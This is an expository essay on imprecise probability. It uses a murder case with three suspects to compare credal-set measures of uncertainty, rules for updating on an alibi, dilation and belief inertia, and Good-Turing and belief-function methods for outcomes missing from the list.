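Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022) examined such measures critically in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) draw on that work in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*. Their main objection is that the gap is only what is left after subtracting one quantity from another, and has no clear meaning of its own.

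Coins show what can go wrong with the remainder. These ranges are for the probability of heads:

| Range for heads | Lower entropy | Upper entropy | Gap | Half the width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.971 | 1 | 0.029 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two ranges are equally wide, but the second has a gap 25 times as large because entropy changes slowly near 0.5 and quickly near 0. The last two ranges have the same gap, although only one of these people knows that heads is no more likely than tails.

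A second approach takes nonspecificity, extended to credal sets, as the measure of ignorance and treats the rest of the upper entropy as chance. For the police who know only that none of the three suspects has a probability above 0.5, the masses are 0.5 on each pair and −0.5 on all three, so the extended nonspecificity is 1.5 − 0.79 = 0.71 bits. The upper entropy is 1.585 bits, which leaves 0.88 bits for chance. But every distribution in the set has an entropy of at least 1 bit, so the chance component is smaller than the entropy of any of them.

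### Distance from certainty

González-García and colleagues define each quantity separately, using distances between distributions. Several distances would do. Their main example is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It leads to three formulas:

- Ignorance (they call it epistemic uncertainty) is half the largest distance between any two distributions in the credal set.
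- Chance (aleatoric uncertainty) is, for a single distribution, 1 minus the highest probability it gives to any outcome. For a credal set it is a range of values, one for each member.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the highest lower bound on the probability of any outcome.

The second quantity is the chance of being wrong when betting on the most likely outcome. The third is the highest chance of being wrong that someone might face after choosing the single safest bet. For the assassins, the total and the chance component are both 0.5 for either detective, because a bet on Mary is wrong with probability 0.5 whether or not anyone divides the men's share. Ignorance is 0.25 when the share is undivided, because the distributions that put all of the men's probability on Peter and all of it on Paul are 0.5 apart. It is zero when the share is split evenly.

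González-García and colleagues prove that neither ignorance nor chance can exceed the total, but the two don't add up to it. They leave chance as a range because reducing it to one number means choosing among distributions that the evidence doesn't distinguish. With two outcomes, ignorance is half the width of the range, which is the last column for the coins. The total then equals the lowest value for chance plus twice the ignorance, which matches the earlier formulas of Hüllermeier and colleagues.

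The largest distance also takes much less computation, because it only requires comparing each pair of models. Extended nonspecificity has a term for every non-empty subset of the possible answers, which means 1,023 terms for ten answers and about 10^30 for a hundred.

Because the measure depends on the extremes, it is sensitive to a single bad model. If nine models give heads a probability of 0.9 and a tenth gives 0.2, ignorance is 0.35, and removing the tenth reduces it to zero. González-García and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity but attribute it to a credal set that misrepresents the uncertainty, not to the measure. Designing a measure to ignore the tenth model would require assuming that this model was the one in error.

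The measure also doesn't depend on the number of alternatives. Complete ignorance scores 0.5 and total uncertainty scores 1, whether there are two suspects or a thousand. This fails Dezert and Tchamova's requirements, and it is probably a flaw in the case of suspects, since a detective with a thousand is more uncertain than one with two. In the example of the man from France, Ireland or Great Britain, it is an advantage, because merging Ireland and Great Britain changes neither score.

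## What does new evidence do to uncommitted probability?

Peter turns out to have an alibi, because detectives were questioning him at the police station about another crime when Mr. Jones died. That leaves Paul and Mary. The probability that Mary did it is now 2/3, 1/2, or anywhere from 1/2 to 1, depending on how the detective treated the 0.5 assigned to the two men but not divided between them.

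### Four ways to use the alibi

A strict Bayesian starts with 0.25 each for Peter and Paul and 0.5 for Mary. Conditioning removes Peter and divides the other two numbers by 0.75, so Paul gets 1/3 and Mary gets 2/3.

Someone who kept the whole credal set can update it in two ways, which Voorbraak calls conditioning and constraining. Conditioning the set means applying ordinary conditioning to every distribution in it. Once Peter is ruled out, a distribution that gave Peter x, Paul 0.5 − x and Mary 0.5 gives Mary 0.5/(1 − x), so her probability ranges from 0.5 (if x was 0) to 1 (if x was 0.5). Constraining the set means deleting every distribution that gives Peter a probability above zero and leaving the rest unchanged. Only the distribution that gives Paul and Mary 0.5 each remains.

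Dempster's rule pairs each set from one piece of evidence with each set from the other and multiplies their masses. It assigns each product to the set of outcomes the two sets share, or discards the product if they share none. It then rescales the remaining masses so that they add up to 1. Peter's alibi puts a mass of 1 on {Paul, Mary}. This set shares only Paul with {Peter, Paul}, so the 0.5 on {Peter, Paul} moves to Paul, and Mary stays at 0.5. If the desk sergeant who vouches for Peter is reliable only 80 per cent of the time, the alibi puts 0.8 on {Paul, Mary} and 0.2 on all three suspects. Paul then gets 0.4, {Peter, Paul} keeps 0.1, and Mary stays at 0.5.

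Constraining and Dempster's rule agree about the alibi but can disagree about other evidence. If the detective learns instead that the killer was a man, Dempster's rule discards Mary's mass and rescales the men's mass to 1. Constraining fails because no distribution in the set gives Mary zero probability.

Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, give formulas for the bounds that come from conditioning the set, so nobody has to go through its members. For an event A and evidence B,

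lower bound = Bel(A and B) / (Bel(A and B) + Pl(B without A))

upper bound = Pl(A and B) / (Pl(A and B) + Bel(B without A)).

For Mary, the lower bound is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 and the upper bound is 0.5/(0.5 + 0) = 1. Dempster's upper bound is Pl(A and B)/Pl(B), which for Mary is 0.5/1 = 0.5.

### Is the alibi evidence about the coin?

Smets defended the answer 1/2. He argued that the belief that a man did it was never divided between Peter and Paul, so when Peter is ruled out, all of it passes to Paul. He developed this into the transferable belief model, which treats masses as degrees of belief, not as bounds on an unknown probability. *The Dynamic of Belief in the Transferable Belief Model and Specialization-Generalization Matrices* (2013) derives Dempster's conditioning from a principle of minimal commitment. New evidence may move mass from a set to smaller sets inside it. The result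 must leave no mass on excluded outcomes and otherwise commit the reasoner to as little as possible. Given Peter's alibi, the only move that does this is from {Peter, Paul} to Paul.

Fagin and Halpern defend the range from 1/2 to 1, and Voorbraak agrees. He argues that the more likely one thinks Big Boss was to choose Peter after heads, the more Peter's alibi counts against heads. If Big Boss always sends Peter after heads, the alibi proves that the coin landed tails, and if he never does, the alibi doesn't change the probability of heads. Nobody knows how Big Boss chooses, so nobody can pick a single number in the range.

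Fagin and Halpern show that Dempster's rule gives the answer for a changed story, in which whoever makes the undetermined choice picks something compatible with the evidence whenever possible. Here, exactly 1/2 is right only if Big Boss was always going to send Paul. But if Paul had been the one with the alibi, the rule would also have left Mary at 1/2, which is right only if Big Boss was always going to send Peter.

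Suppose the detective puts Mary's probability at exactly 1/2 after the alibi and is about to read a report on how Big Boss chooses between the men. If the report gives r as the probability that he chooses Peter, Mary's probability becomes 0.5/(1 − 0.5r), which is 0.5 for r = 0, 0.56 for r = 0.2 and 0.91 for r = 0.9. No value of r can lower it below 1/2. A detective who knows this should already think that 1/2 is too low, unless sure that Big Boss never sends Peter. Friedman used the same kind of argument against maximum entropy, applied to the middle faces of the die.

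Dempster's rule can lead to a sure loss, as the story of the three prisoners shows. Two of the prisoners a, b and c will die, and the third, chosen at random, will be pardoned. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully names b. If a has the pardon, the jailer could have named either b or c. Let α be the probability that he names b in that case. Then a's chance of living is α/(1 + α), which is 1/3 if the jailer chooses at random and can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 whichever prisoner the jailer names. So before asking, a would sell for $34 a ticket that pays $100 if he lives, and after hearing either name he would buy it back for $49, losing $15 whether he lives or dies.

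Critics such as the philosopher Isaac Levi assume that some probability exists for how the jailer or Big Boss chooses, even if nobody knows it. *Jeffrey's rule of conditioning generalized to belief functions* (2013) defends Smets's view by rejecting this assumption as a "Bayesian dogma". Without such a probability, there is no α to put in the formula. That defence may be fair for some kinds of evidence, but it is hard to accept for the assassins. Big Boss chose somehow, and even if he has a favourite, the right answer is 0.5 or 1, depending on who it is. Defenders of the transferable belief model also grant that its conditioning doesn't suit every kind of new information. *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (2013) considers three ways of learning about which of three soldiers is guarding which of three posts, and Dempster's conditioning fits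 only one.

### Did the alibi increase ignorance?

The measures from the previous section give these values in bits, before and after the alibi:

| State of belief | Mary | Upper entropy | Lower entropy | Gap | Nonspecificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided, before the alibi | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After conditioning the set | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After constraining or Dempster's rule | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
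| Even split, before the alibi | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Even split, after the alibi | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0 | 0 |

When the detective conditions the set on the alibi, upper entropy falls because there is one fewer suspect. But the gap between upper and lower entropy doubles, and nonspecificity doesn't change. The alibi therefore increases the detective's ignorance as measured by the gap, but has no effect on it as measured by nonspecificity.

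The measures disagree because the alibi changes which suspects share the undivided 0.5. Before the alibi, it lay between Peter and Paul, and the killer was equally likely to be a man or a woman. Afterwards, it lies between Paul and Mary. Nonspecificity stays the same because a mass of 0.5 on one pair counts as much as 0.5 on another. The gap grows because the probability that Mary is the killer could now be as high as 1, which brings the lower entropy down to zero. Voorbraak's provisional measure is the difference between the upper and lower probabilities of an event, averaged over all eight sets of suspects. It is 0.25 both before and after the alibi.

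Constraining removes all of the ignorance by any of these measures. This is implausible when the evidence is an alibi, because the detective learns nothing from it about Big Boss's habits.

### Dilation

Mary's probability was exactly 0.5 before the alibi and is a range afterwards. Only one of the possible results produces a range, because her probability would have been exactly zero if Peter had turned out to be guilty. Dilation is the stranger case in which the range widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. This happens when we condition the set in the story of the prisoners. Prisoner a's chance of living goes from exactly 1/3 to somewhere between 0 and 1/2, whichever name the jailer gives.

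Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, give a less artificial example. A clinical trial randomly assigns one of two patients, Oreta and Tang, to treatment I and the other to treatment II. By symmetry, the probability that Oreta will improve more than Tang is exactly 1/2. Once we learn who got which treatment, but know nothing about the treatments themselves, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

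The philosopher Roger White thinks dilation shows something wrong with credal sets. In his puzzle, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), a friend takes a statement about which we know nothing. The friend paints over a fair coin so that we can't tell heads from tails, then writes the statement on one side and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The coin lands with the statement facing up. Before the toss, heads had a probability of 1/2. Conditioning the set on this result gives heads any probability from 0 to 1, and the same would have happened if the negation had landed facing up. White appeals to the reflection principle, by which people who know what they will believe tomorrow should believe it today. Since heads will have the range from 0 to 1 either way, the principle implies that it should have that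 range even before the toss.

Defenders of credal sets can reply that the two wide ranges come from different sets. A member that gives the statement a probability of 0.9 moves heads to 0.9 if the statement lands facing up and to 0.1 if the negation does, and these average to 1/2. Every member satisfies the reflection principle in this way, and only the outer bounds look the same in both cases. Gong and Meng make a similar point about the prisoners. If the jailer names b, the upper limit of 1/2 requires that he always name b when he could name either prisoner. If he names c, it requires that he never name b when he has that choice, so no single jailer can produce the limit in both cases.

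The result is also much less puzzling given that a coin that has landed with the statement up shows heads exactly if the statement is true. Someone with no idea whether the statement is true can hardly be sure that heads has a probability of 1/2. The joint entropy of the coin and the statement supports this, since it ranges from 1 to 2 bits before the toss and from 0 to 1 bit after it, so the range is 1 bit wide both times. Seeing the coin connects existing ignorance about the statement to heads.

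Dilation causes trouble for anyone who reads a narrow range as a sign of good evidence. In the clinical trial, the exact 1/2 came from the random assignment, not from any knowledge of the treatments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that a range can be narrow for reasons other than a lot of evidence. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) points out that dilation also conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

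Whether dilation is a defect may depend on how the range is used. Gong and Meng think dilation is troubling if the range is an estimate of some true probability, since inference is supposed to tighten estimates. If the ends of the range are prices for bets, a wider range only keeps its holder from making some bets, whereas the sure loss from Dempster's rule is unacceptable. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider changing the updating rule or excluding the sets that dilate. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes a model with confidences about confidences. Its lower levels can still dilate but, if a conjecture holds, the highest level effectively prevents dilation for the outcomes themselves.

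Constriction, the opposite of dilation, would narrow a range whatever we observe. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, prove that conditioning a set can't do this when the experiment has finitely many possible results. By the law of total probability, if a member of the set gives an event its lowest probability, that member's probabilities after each possible result must average to the same value. At least one result therefore leaves the lower bound where it was or lowers it. Exceptions are possible with infinitely many results and a range that excludes its own endpoints. Maximum entropy, by contrast, narrows Peter's range from 0 to 0.5 down to 0.25 without any experiment. Gong and Meng ask of narrowing in general why the range ever included values that pure thought can eliminate.

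### Evidence about the case and evidence about the prior

Voorbraak thinks conditioning and constraining serve different purposes, because conditioning mainly reduces uncertainty while constraining mainly reduces ignorance. Constraining only deletes distributions, so it can't widen the bounds on any event, but conditioning can, as it did for Mary.

Constraining also preserves what the detective has already accepted. In the original set, Mary's probability was 0.5 because of the coin toss. Conditioning on the alibi lost this value, even though the alibi doesn't contradict the coin toss. For Voorbraak, this makes constraining the counterpart of adding a sentence to a list of accepted sentences. Constraining can also take a person from complete ignorance to any state of belief that a list of constraints can describe. The person can add the constraints in any order without losing any, whereas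 updates to a single distribution can lose them. Conditioning can't take a person from complete ignorance to all of these states. For example, someone who starts with every distribution over the three suspects and conditions on Peter's innocence has every distribution over Paul and Mary, and conditioning on further events won't produce the 0.5 of a coin toss.

Whether to constrain or condition depends on the evidence. The alibi is specific evidence about this murder. An undercover agent's report that Big Boss had decided to send Paul if the coin landed heads is general evidence about the probabilities before the murder. Both imply that Peter is innocent. Constraining is the right operation for the report and leaves Mary's probability at 0.5. Conditioning is the right operation for the alibi and gives her a probability anywhere from 0.5 to 1. On this reading, Smets's answer would be correct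 if the detective had received the agent's report instead of the alibi.

Gong and Meng find the same ambiguity in an example by the statistician Andrew Gelman. A boxer will fight a wrestler, and nobody knows anything about their chances. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness then tells us that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. If the witness happened to see that the two results matched, the boxer's chance of winning should stay anywhere between 0 and 1. If the witness means that the coin decided the fight, the chance is 1/2. Conditioning the set gives the first answer, and Dempster's rule gives the second. The witness's statement isn't enough to determine which answer is right, so we also need to know what the witness could have said instead.

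Voorbraak admits that the distinction between specific and general evidence is hard to make precise. His thesis about ignorance also depends on measures of it that he calls provisional. By his average of the ranges, conditioning on the alibi left ignorance unchanged. Still, the part about constraining holds for any reasonable measure based on the width of the ranges, since deleting members can't widen a range.

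### A report that arrives late

Suppose the detective has conditioned the set on the alibi and then reads an older report from the undercover agent. According to the report, Big Boss tosses a second fair coin after heads to choose between Peter and Paul, so the two men had equal probabilities before the alibi.

If the detective imposes the report of an even split between Peter and Paul on the set of distributions already conditioned on Peter's alibi, Peter is at zero, so Paul must be too, and Mary is certainly guilty. If the detective instead used the alibi as a constraint, Peter would be at zero and Paul at 0.5, which contradicts the report. Neither result makes sense. Imposing the report on the original set leaves only the distribution with the even split, and conditioning that distribution on the alibi gives Mary a probability of 2/3.

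For this reason Voorbraak holds that constraining should always come before conditioning. Several constraints can go in any order among themselves, and so can several conditionings, but a constraint and a conditioning can't be swapped. The same procedure works if the agent gives a vaguer report, saying only that Big Boss sends Peter at most half the time. Constraining and then conditioning then gives Mary a probability from 0.5 to 2/3.

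Now suppose the agent invented the report about the second coin. The detective can't undo it by updating the current state, because the set has shrunk to a single distribution, and neither conditioning nor constraining can turn one distribution into several. The detective has to return to the original set, leave out the report and condition on the alibi again, which restores the range from 0.5 to 1. If the alibi had been discredited instead and the report had stood, the even split would have returned, with Mary at 0.5. As with a single distribution, the detective needs a record of the starting point and the evidence to make either correction.

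The upper and lower probabilities of each event can leave out information that an update needs. In an example adapted from Fagin and Halpern, the detective knows that Peter and Paul are equally likely, each with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. If Mary then turns out to be innocent, each man has a probability of exactly 1/2. But the bounds don't record that the men are equally likely, so putting them into the formulas for conditioning gives each man a range from 1/3 to 2/3. Updates that keep only the bounds can therefore depend on the order in which the evidence arrives, whereas Dempster's conditioning gives the same result in any order.

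### Starting from nothing

Suppose the detective learns that the killer was a man but still has no idea whether it was Peter or Paul. The probability that it was Peter can be anything from 0 to 1. A witness then makes a statement that is nine times as probable if Peter did it as if Paul did. This raises a starting probability of 0.5 to 0.9, 0.01 to 0.083, and 0.0001 to 0.0009. Every probability between 0 and 1 can be reached from some lower starting value, so the range is still 0 to 1, however many such witnesses testify.

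Philosophers call this belief inertia, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem back at least to Levi in 1980. Gong and Meng prove a general version for evidence whose lower probability is above zero. Dempster's rule does allow learning in such cases. If the witness, who is 80 per cent reliable, names Peter, the evidence assigns 0.8 to Peter and 0.2 to the pair, so belief in Peter rises from 0 to 0.8. But Dempster's rule is also the one that leads to losing money in the story of the prisoners. Gong and Meng observe that avoiding sure loss and allowing learning from complete ignorance both look like basic requirements, but that none of the three rules they compare meets both.

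Peter Walley, a statistician who wrote an influential 1991 book on sets of probabilities, wasn't troubled. Complete ignorance is "a rather trivial state of uncertainty", he wrote, and a set that represents it can't be expected to do much. His remedy was to start from a nearly vacuous set, one that makes almost no claims about the outcome.

A coin of unknown bias shows how this works. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, uses distributions that give the next toss a probability of heads of

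(γλ + h) / (λ + n)

after h heads in n tosses. The starting probability is γ, and λ sets how slowly it changes. One can think of λ as a number of imaginary earlier tosses, a share γ of which landed heads. Now fix λ and put every γ between 0 and 1, not including the endpoints, into the set. Before any tosses, heads can have any probability between 0 and 1, and yet the set learns:

| Evidence | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
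|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.636 to 0.727 | 0.583 to 0.750 | 0.350 to 0.850 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.699 to 0.700 | 0.699 to 0.701 | 0.693 to 0.703 |

The set is as vague as possible about the next toss, but all its members share the same λ, so they agree on how the tosses relate to one another. If λ could also take any value, inertia would return. With λ at a million, 700 heads in 1,000 tosses leave a range from 0.0007 to 0.9997. Bradley suggests that λ is a matter of epistemic taste. That's reasonable, but it gives up part of the original motive for credal sets, which was to choose their members on the evidence alone. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, examines the version of the theory that admits every distribution compatible with the evidence, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he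 finds that inertia is quite a general problem. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma, in which the ways out of inertia seem to create new conflicts with the view that beliefs should reflect only evidence.

Another proposal changes the updating rule to drop members that gave the evidence a very low probability, say less than a tenth of the highest probability any member gave it. One witness with a likelihood ratio of nine to one eliminates no members. Two independent witnesses, with a combined ratio of 81 to 1, eliminate every member that initially gave Peter a probability below 0.089, and the remaining members now give him at least 0.89. The choice of a tenth is no better justified than the choice of λ.

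For the suspects, Walley's remedy means starting Peter's probability of guilt at a range that excludes 0 and 1, say 0.01 to 0.99. Three independent witnesses, each of whose testimony favors his guilt by nine to one, then raise the lower bound to 0.88. If the lower bound had started at 0.001, the same testimony would have raised it only to 0.42.

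## What if the true outcome is not on the list?

All of these updates move probability among Peter, Paul and Mary. Even if a stranger killed Mr. Jones, the detective's probabilities for the three suspects add up to 1. The stranger therefore has probability zero, and conditioning can't raise it, whatever the evidence.

Entropy does not measure whether the list of outcomes is complete. Shannon's formula has one term for each outcome on the list, so the probabilities assigned to Mary, Peter and Paul have an entropy of 1.5 bits whether or not one of them is the killer. If the killer is a stranger, a detective who asks first about Mary and then about Peter will truthfully be told no both times, and will wrongly arrest Paul.

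Falling entropy can be just as misleading. Suppose Peter and then Paul turn out to have alibis. The entropy drops from 1.5 bits to 0.92 and then to zero, and the probability that Mary is guilty rises to 1. If Mary has an alibi too, conditioning on it would require dividing by zero.

In *Certainly Strange*, de Wolff, van Rooij and Kwisthout (2021) argue that not knowing a concept is missing from one's model is distinct from the uncertainty Shannon entropy measures. To realise that a concept is missing, a Bayesian would have to compare the probabilities of concepts inside the model with those of concepts outside it, but the outside ones have no probabilities. The paper announces a formal analysis, but the published text is a one-paragraph conference abstract that doesn't include it. The argument holds for a model that gives all its probability to listed concepts. A modeller can instead reserve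 some probability for unlisted ones, but must then decide how much to reserve and how to measure the uncertainty within it.

### Probabilities that add up to less than 1

Suppose the detective gives Peter 0.5 and Paul 0.3, and keeps 0.2 for people who aren't on the list. In 1961 the Hungarian mathematician Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, extended entropy to such "incomplete" distributions, whose total is below 1. His formula is

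H = (sum of p × log2(1/p)) / (sum of p).

For the detective this is (0.5 + 0.521) / 0.8 = 1.28 bits.

Rényi derived the formula from five postulates. Entropies of independent distributions must add. Together with continuity and a value of 1 bit for a single probability of 1/2, this makes the entropy of a single probability p equal to log2(1/p). Combining two incomplete distributions must then give the average of their entropies, weighted by their totals. Peter alone has 1 bit and Paul alone has 1.74, and their average with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 is 1.28. (The remaining postulate is that the order of the outcomes doesn't matter.)

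The 1.28 bits split into two parts. If we rescale Peter and Paul to 0.625 and 0.375, their entropy is 0.95 bits. The other 0.32 bits are log2(1/0.8), the surprise of learning that the killer is on the list. The result therefore depends on how much probability is unlisted. If Peter had 0.005 and Paul 0.003, the formula would give 7.92 bits. But it averages only over the cases in which the killer is on the list, so it doesn't depend on who else the killer might be.

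To include the other cases, we have to decide how many outcomes share the 0.2:

| Treatment of the unlisted 0.2 | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| Ignore it and rescale the rest | 0.95 |
| Rényi's formula | 1.28 |
| One outcome, "someone else" | 1.49 |
| Ten equally likely strangers | 2.15 |
| A million equally likely strangers | 5.47 |

Each doubling of the number of strangers adds 0.2 bits, so the entropy has no upper limit. The total can't be calculated without an estimate of that number.

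Rényi interpreted an incomplete distribution as describing an experiment whose result we can't always observe, such as reading an instrument that fails one day in five. The possible readings are known, and only the observation is sometimes missing. His formula suits that case better than the detective's.

### Estimating the unseen share

So far the 0.2 is made up, but a record of similar cases can supply a better number. Suppose the police know who carried out 20 earlier murders for Big Boss. Mary did seven, Peter five, Paul three and a woman named Ann two, and three other people did one each. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next killer is someone new is the share of these murders done by people who appear in the record exactly once, which is 3/20 = 0.15.

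An ecologist who catches N animals, n1 of which are the only ones caught from their species, should estimate the probability that the next animal belongs to a new species at about n1/N. The statistician I. J. Good published this result in 1953 in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, which discusses animal species and literary vocabulary. He credited the main formula to Alan Turing.

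The easiest way to understand the estimate is to take out each murder in turn and check whether its killer appears among the other 19. The killer does for 17 murders, and would have been new for the other three. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leave-one-out procedure estimates the unseen share with a mean squared error at most of order 1/n, for a sample of size n from any distribution. Strictly, the procedure estimates the unseen share after n − 1 observations, but this makes little difference. With 100 equally likely outcomes and 100 draws, the unseen share averages 0.366 and the estimate averages 0.370. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate closely tracked the true unseen share in simulations on two distributions over 100 outcomes, one uniform and one heavily uneven.

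The 0.15 has to come from the people already on record. By the same reasoning, everyone who appears r times should together get (r + 1) × n(r+1) / N, where n(r+1) is the number of people who appear r + 1 times. The three people with one murder each share 2 × 1/20 = 0.1, instead of their combined frequency of 0.15. But Ann gets 3 × 1/20 = 0.15, more than her frequency of 0.1, and Paul gets zero because nobody committed exactly four murders. Good therefore recommends smoothing the counts first, and says the method works better with larger numbers.

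The Good-Turing estimate is useful when there are many rare outcomes, as with words. If the i-th most common word has a probability proportional to 1/i², the unseen share is about 0.07 after 100 draws and still about 0.007 after 10,000. Ohannessian and Dahleh, in *Distribution-Dependent Performance of the Good-Turing Estimator for the Missing Mass*, compare the estimate with a guess of 1/n after n draws, whatever the data. The guess does as well in the long run if the list of outcomes is finite or their probabilities fall off very fast. After 100 rolls of a fair die, for example, the unseen share averages about one in 80 million, so either method is close enough.

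It also assumes that every observation is an independent draw from an unchanging source. If Big Boss has just started hiring, the old record will understate the chance of a new killer. *NOVA* (2026), which studies the use of AI to generate discoveries, notes that an item can be new to a sample without being new knowledge or even valid. If a clerk misspelled Peter's name once, the misspelling would count as a fourth person with one murder and raise the estimate to 0.2.

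Someone may want the unseen share of only part of the population, such as the chance that the next killer is a woman nobody has recorded. If one of the three people with a single murder is a woman, the estimate is 1/20. Feldman and colleagues prove that this works if the police chose the category before looking at the record, but it can fail if the record suggested the category. In an extreme case, the police choose "people who appear in this record". The formula still gives 0.15, but nobody in that category is unseen. Accuracy returns if the choice depends only weakly on the sample, or if the police choose from a simple enough family of categories. (One of their applications is to language models, where the unseen share is the mass of facts missing from the training data.)

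A new killer may also resemble a known one, as a cousin would. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) extends the leave-one-out estimate to the chance that the next observation is close to a value seen exactly k times, under any fixed definition of closeness. For k up to half the sample size, the worst-case mean squared error is of order √k/n, no worse in order than for exact matches. This bound holds even when one person is close to several others, and it settles a question Feldman and colleagues left open.

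In physics, the relative weights of the observed states are often known and only their total is missing. Braams (2026), in *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence*, estimates the total by dividing each observed weight by the chance that its state would have turned up at least once. Suppose four draws produce only two states, with weights 3 and 1. The total Z must satisfy

Z = 3 / (1 − (1 − 3/Z)⁴) + 1 / (1 − (1 − 1/Z)⁴),

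which gives Z = 4.67, so about 14 per cent of the weight is unseen. As Braams notes, an estimator of this kind never gives an unseen weight of zero, even if the sample includes every state there is.

None of these shares gives the number of unseen outcomes, which the entropy also requires. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) therefore treats the total probability of the unseen symbols and their number as separate quantities to estimate. A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, forecasts how many new species will appear if a sample grows by a factor of 1 + t:

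new species = t × n1 − t² × n2 + t³ × n3 − …

For the murder record, the formula forecasts 1.4 new killers in the next 10 murders. For the next 20 it forecasts five, which already looks too high, because a 0.15 chance of a new killer per murder would give only three. For the next 40 it forecasts 170, more than four per murder. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the formula can become unstable once the new draws outnumber the old ones.

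### Mass on the empty set

When there is no record to count, a contradiction in the evidence may be the only sign that the list is incomplete. Belief functions normally assign zero mass to the empty set, which contains no outcomes. Smets dropped this requirement in his transferable belief model.

In Smets's version of conditioning, mass on suspects ruled out by the evidence moves to the empty set, and the remaining mass is not rescaled. The detective starts with 0.5 on {Peter, Paul} and 0.5 on Mary. If both men have alibis, the first 0.5 moves to the empty set, and if Mary also has one, the other 0.5 follows. He points out in *About Updating* (2013) that this rule can always be applied, whereas the version with rescaling gives no result when all three have alibis.

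A mass of 1 on the empty set could mean that the killer isn't on the list or that one of the alibis is false. Smets (2013), in *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, allows for both. People can list only the possibilities they can think of, and he treats the mass on the empty set as the belief they would have given to the ones they missed. But in his conclusion he describes it as the amount of contradiction in a person's evidence, and suggests reviewing that evidence and discounting whatever is least reliable. *Reasoning with Mass Distributions* (2013) accepts only the contradiction reading, so it rescales the other masses.

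Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, prefers to leave the list of outcomes incomplete. He puts mass on the empty set to express the fear that something nobody has imagined may happen, and measures it by the amount of conflicting evidence. Mass on the whole frame instead represents suspended judgement among the known suspects. Both masses fall to zero by the end of a detective story.

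Conflict does sometimes deserve this attention. Suppose one witness gives Peter a 0.99 chance of being guilty and Paul 0.01, while another gives Mary 0.99 and Paul 0.01. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales what remains, so Paul becomes certainly guilty, although both witnesses thought his guilt very unlikely. Smets's version doesn't rescale, so it leaves 0.0001 on Paul and puts 0.9999 on the empty set. Smets says that a similar counterexample from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh led him to give up rescaling. *FNBT* (2025) analyses the same failure for sources that work from different lists. Dempster's rule then gives all the weight to the outcomes the sources have in common, and later evidence can't reverse this.

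But conflict can also appear when the list is complete. In an example from *Dempster-Shafer Belief Function* (2017), two independent experts each give a statement a belief of 0.7 and its negation 0.3. Smets's rule gives 0.49 to the statement, 0.09 to its negation and 0.42 to the empty set, so belief in both falls even though the experts agree. Dempster's rule rescales the first two numbers to sum to 1, giving 0.84 and 0.16. With ten such experts, Smets's rule would put 0.97 on the empty set. This conflict can't mean that a possibility is missing, since either the statement or its negation must be true.

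Mary's alibi causes a similar false alarm. If only she has one, Smets's rule puts 0.5 on the empty set, but there is no reason to suspect a stranger. Her innocence shows only that the coin landed heads, which a fair coin does half the time.

Smets gives two reasons for not rescaling. First, plausibility is the most support an outcome could ever receive, so conditioning can't raise it. Rescaling would raise it for the two men. He admits that this argument depends on his definition of plausibility. Second, he requires that if a random device chooses between two states of belief, conditioning each and then averaging gives the same result as averaging and then conditioning. A Bayesian would reject this requirement, because evidence can also show which state the device probably chose.

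*The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) offers a simpler treatment that adds one more outcome, "none of these", and returns to an ordinary frame. This can reproduce Smets's results exactly if every set also includes the extra outcome. The detective then has 0.5 on {Peter, Paul, none of these} and 0.5 on {Mary, none of these}, and Mary's alibi moves the second 0.5 to "none of these". The rule then assumes that no evidence ever counts against someone not on the list, which would be strange if the detective knows that Big Boss ordered the murder and employs only three assassins.

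### When a new suspect appears

Someone may later notice the missing possibility. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, observes that orthodox Bayesianism has no rule for this because it treats all learning as an update of prior beliefs. There are three main proposals for handling it.

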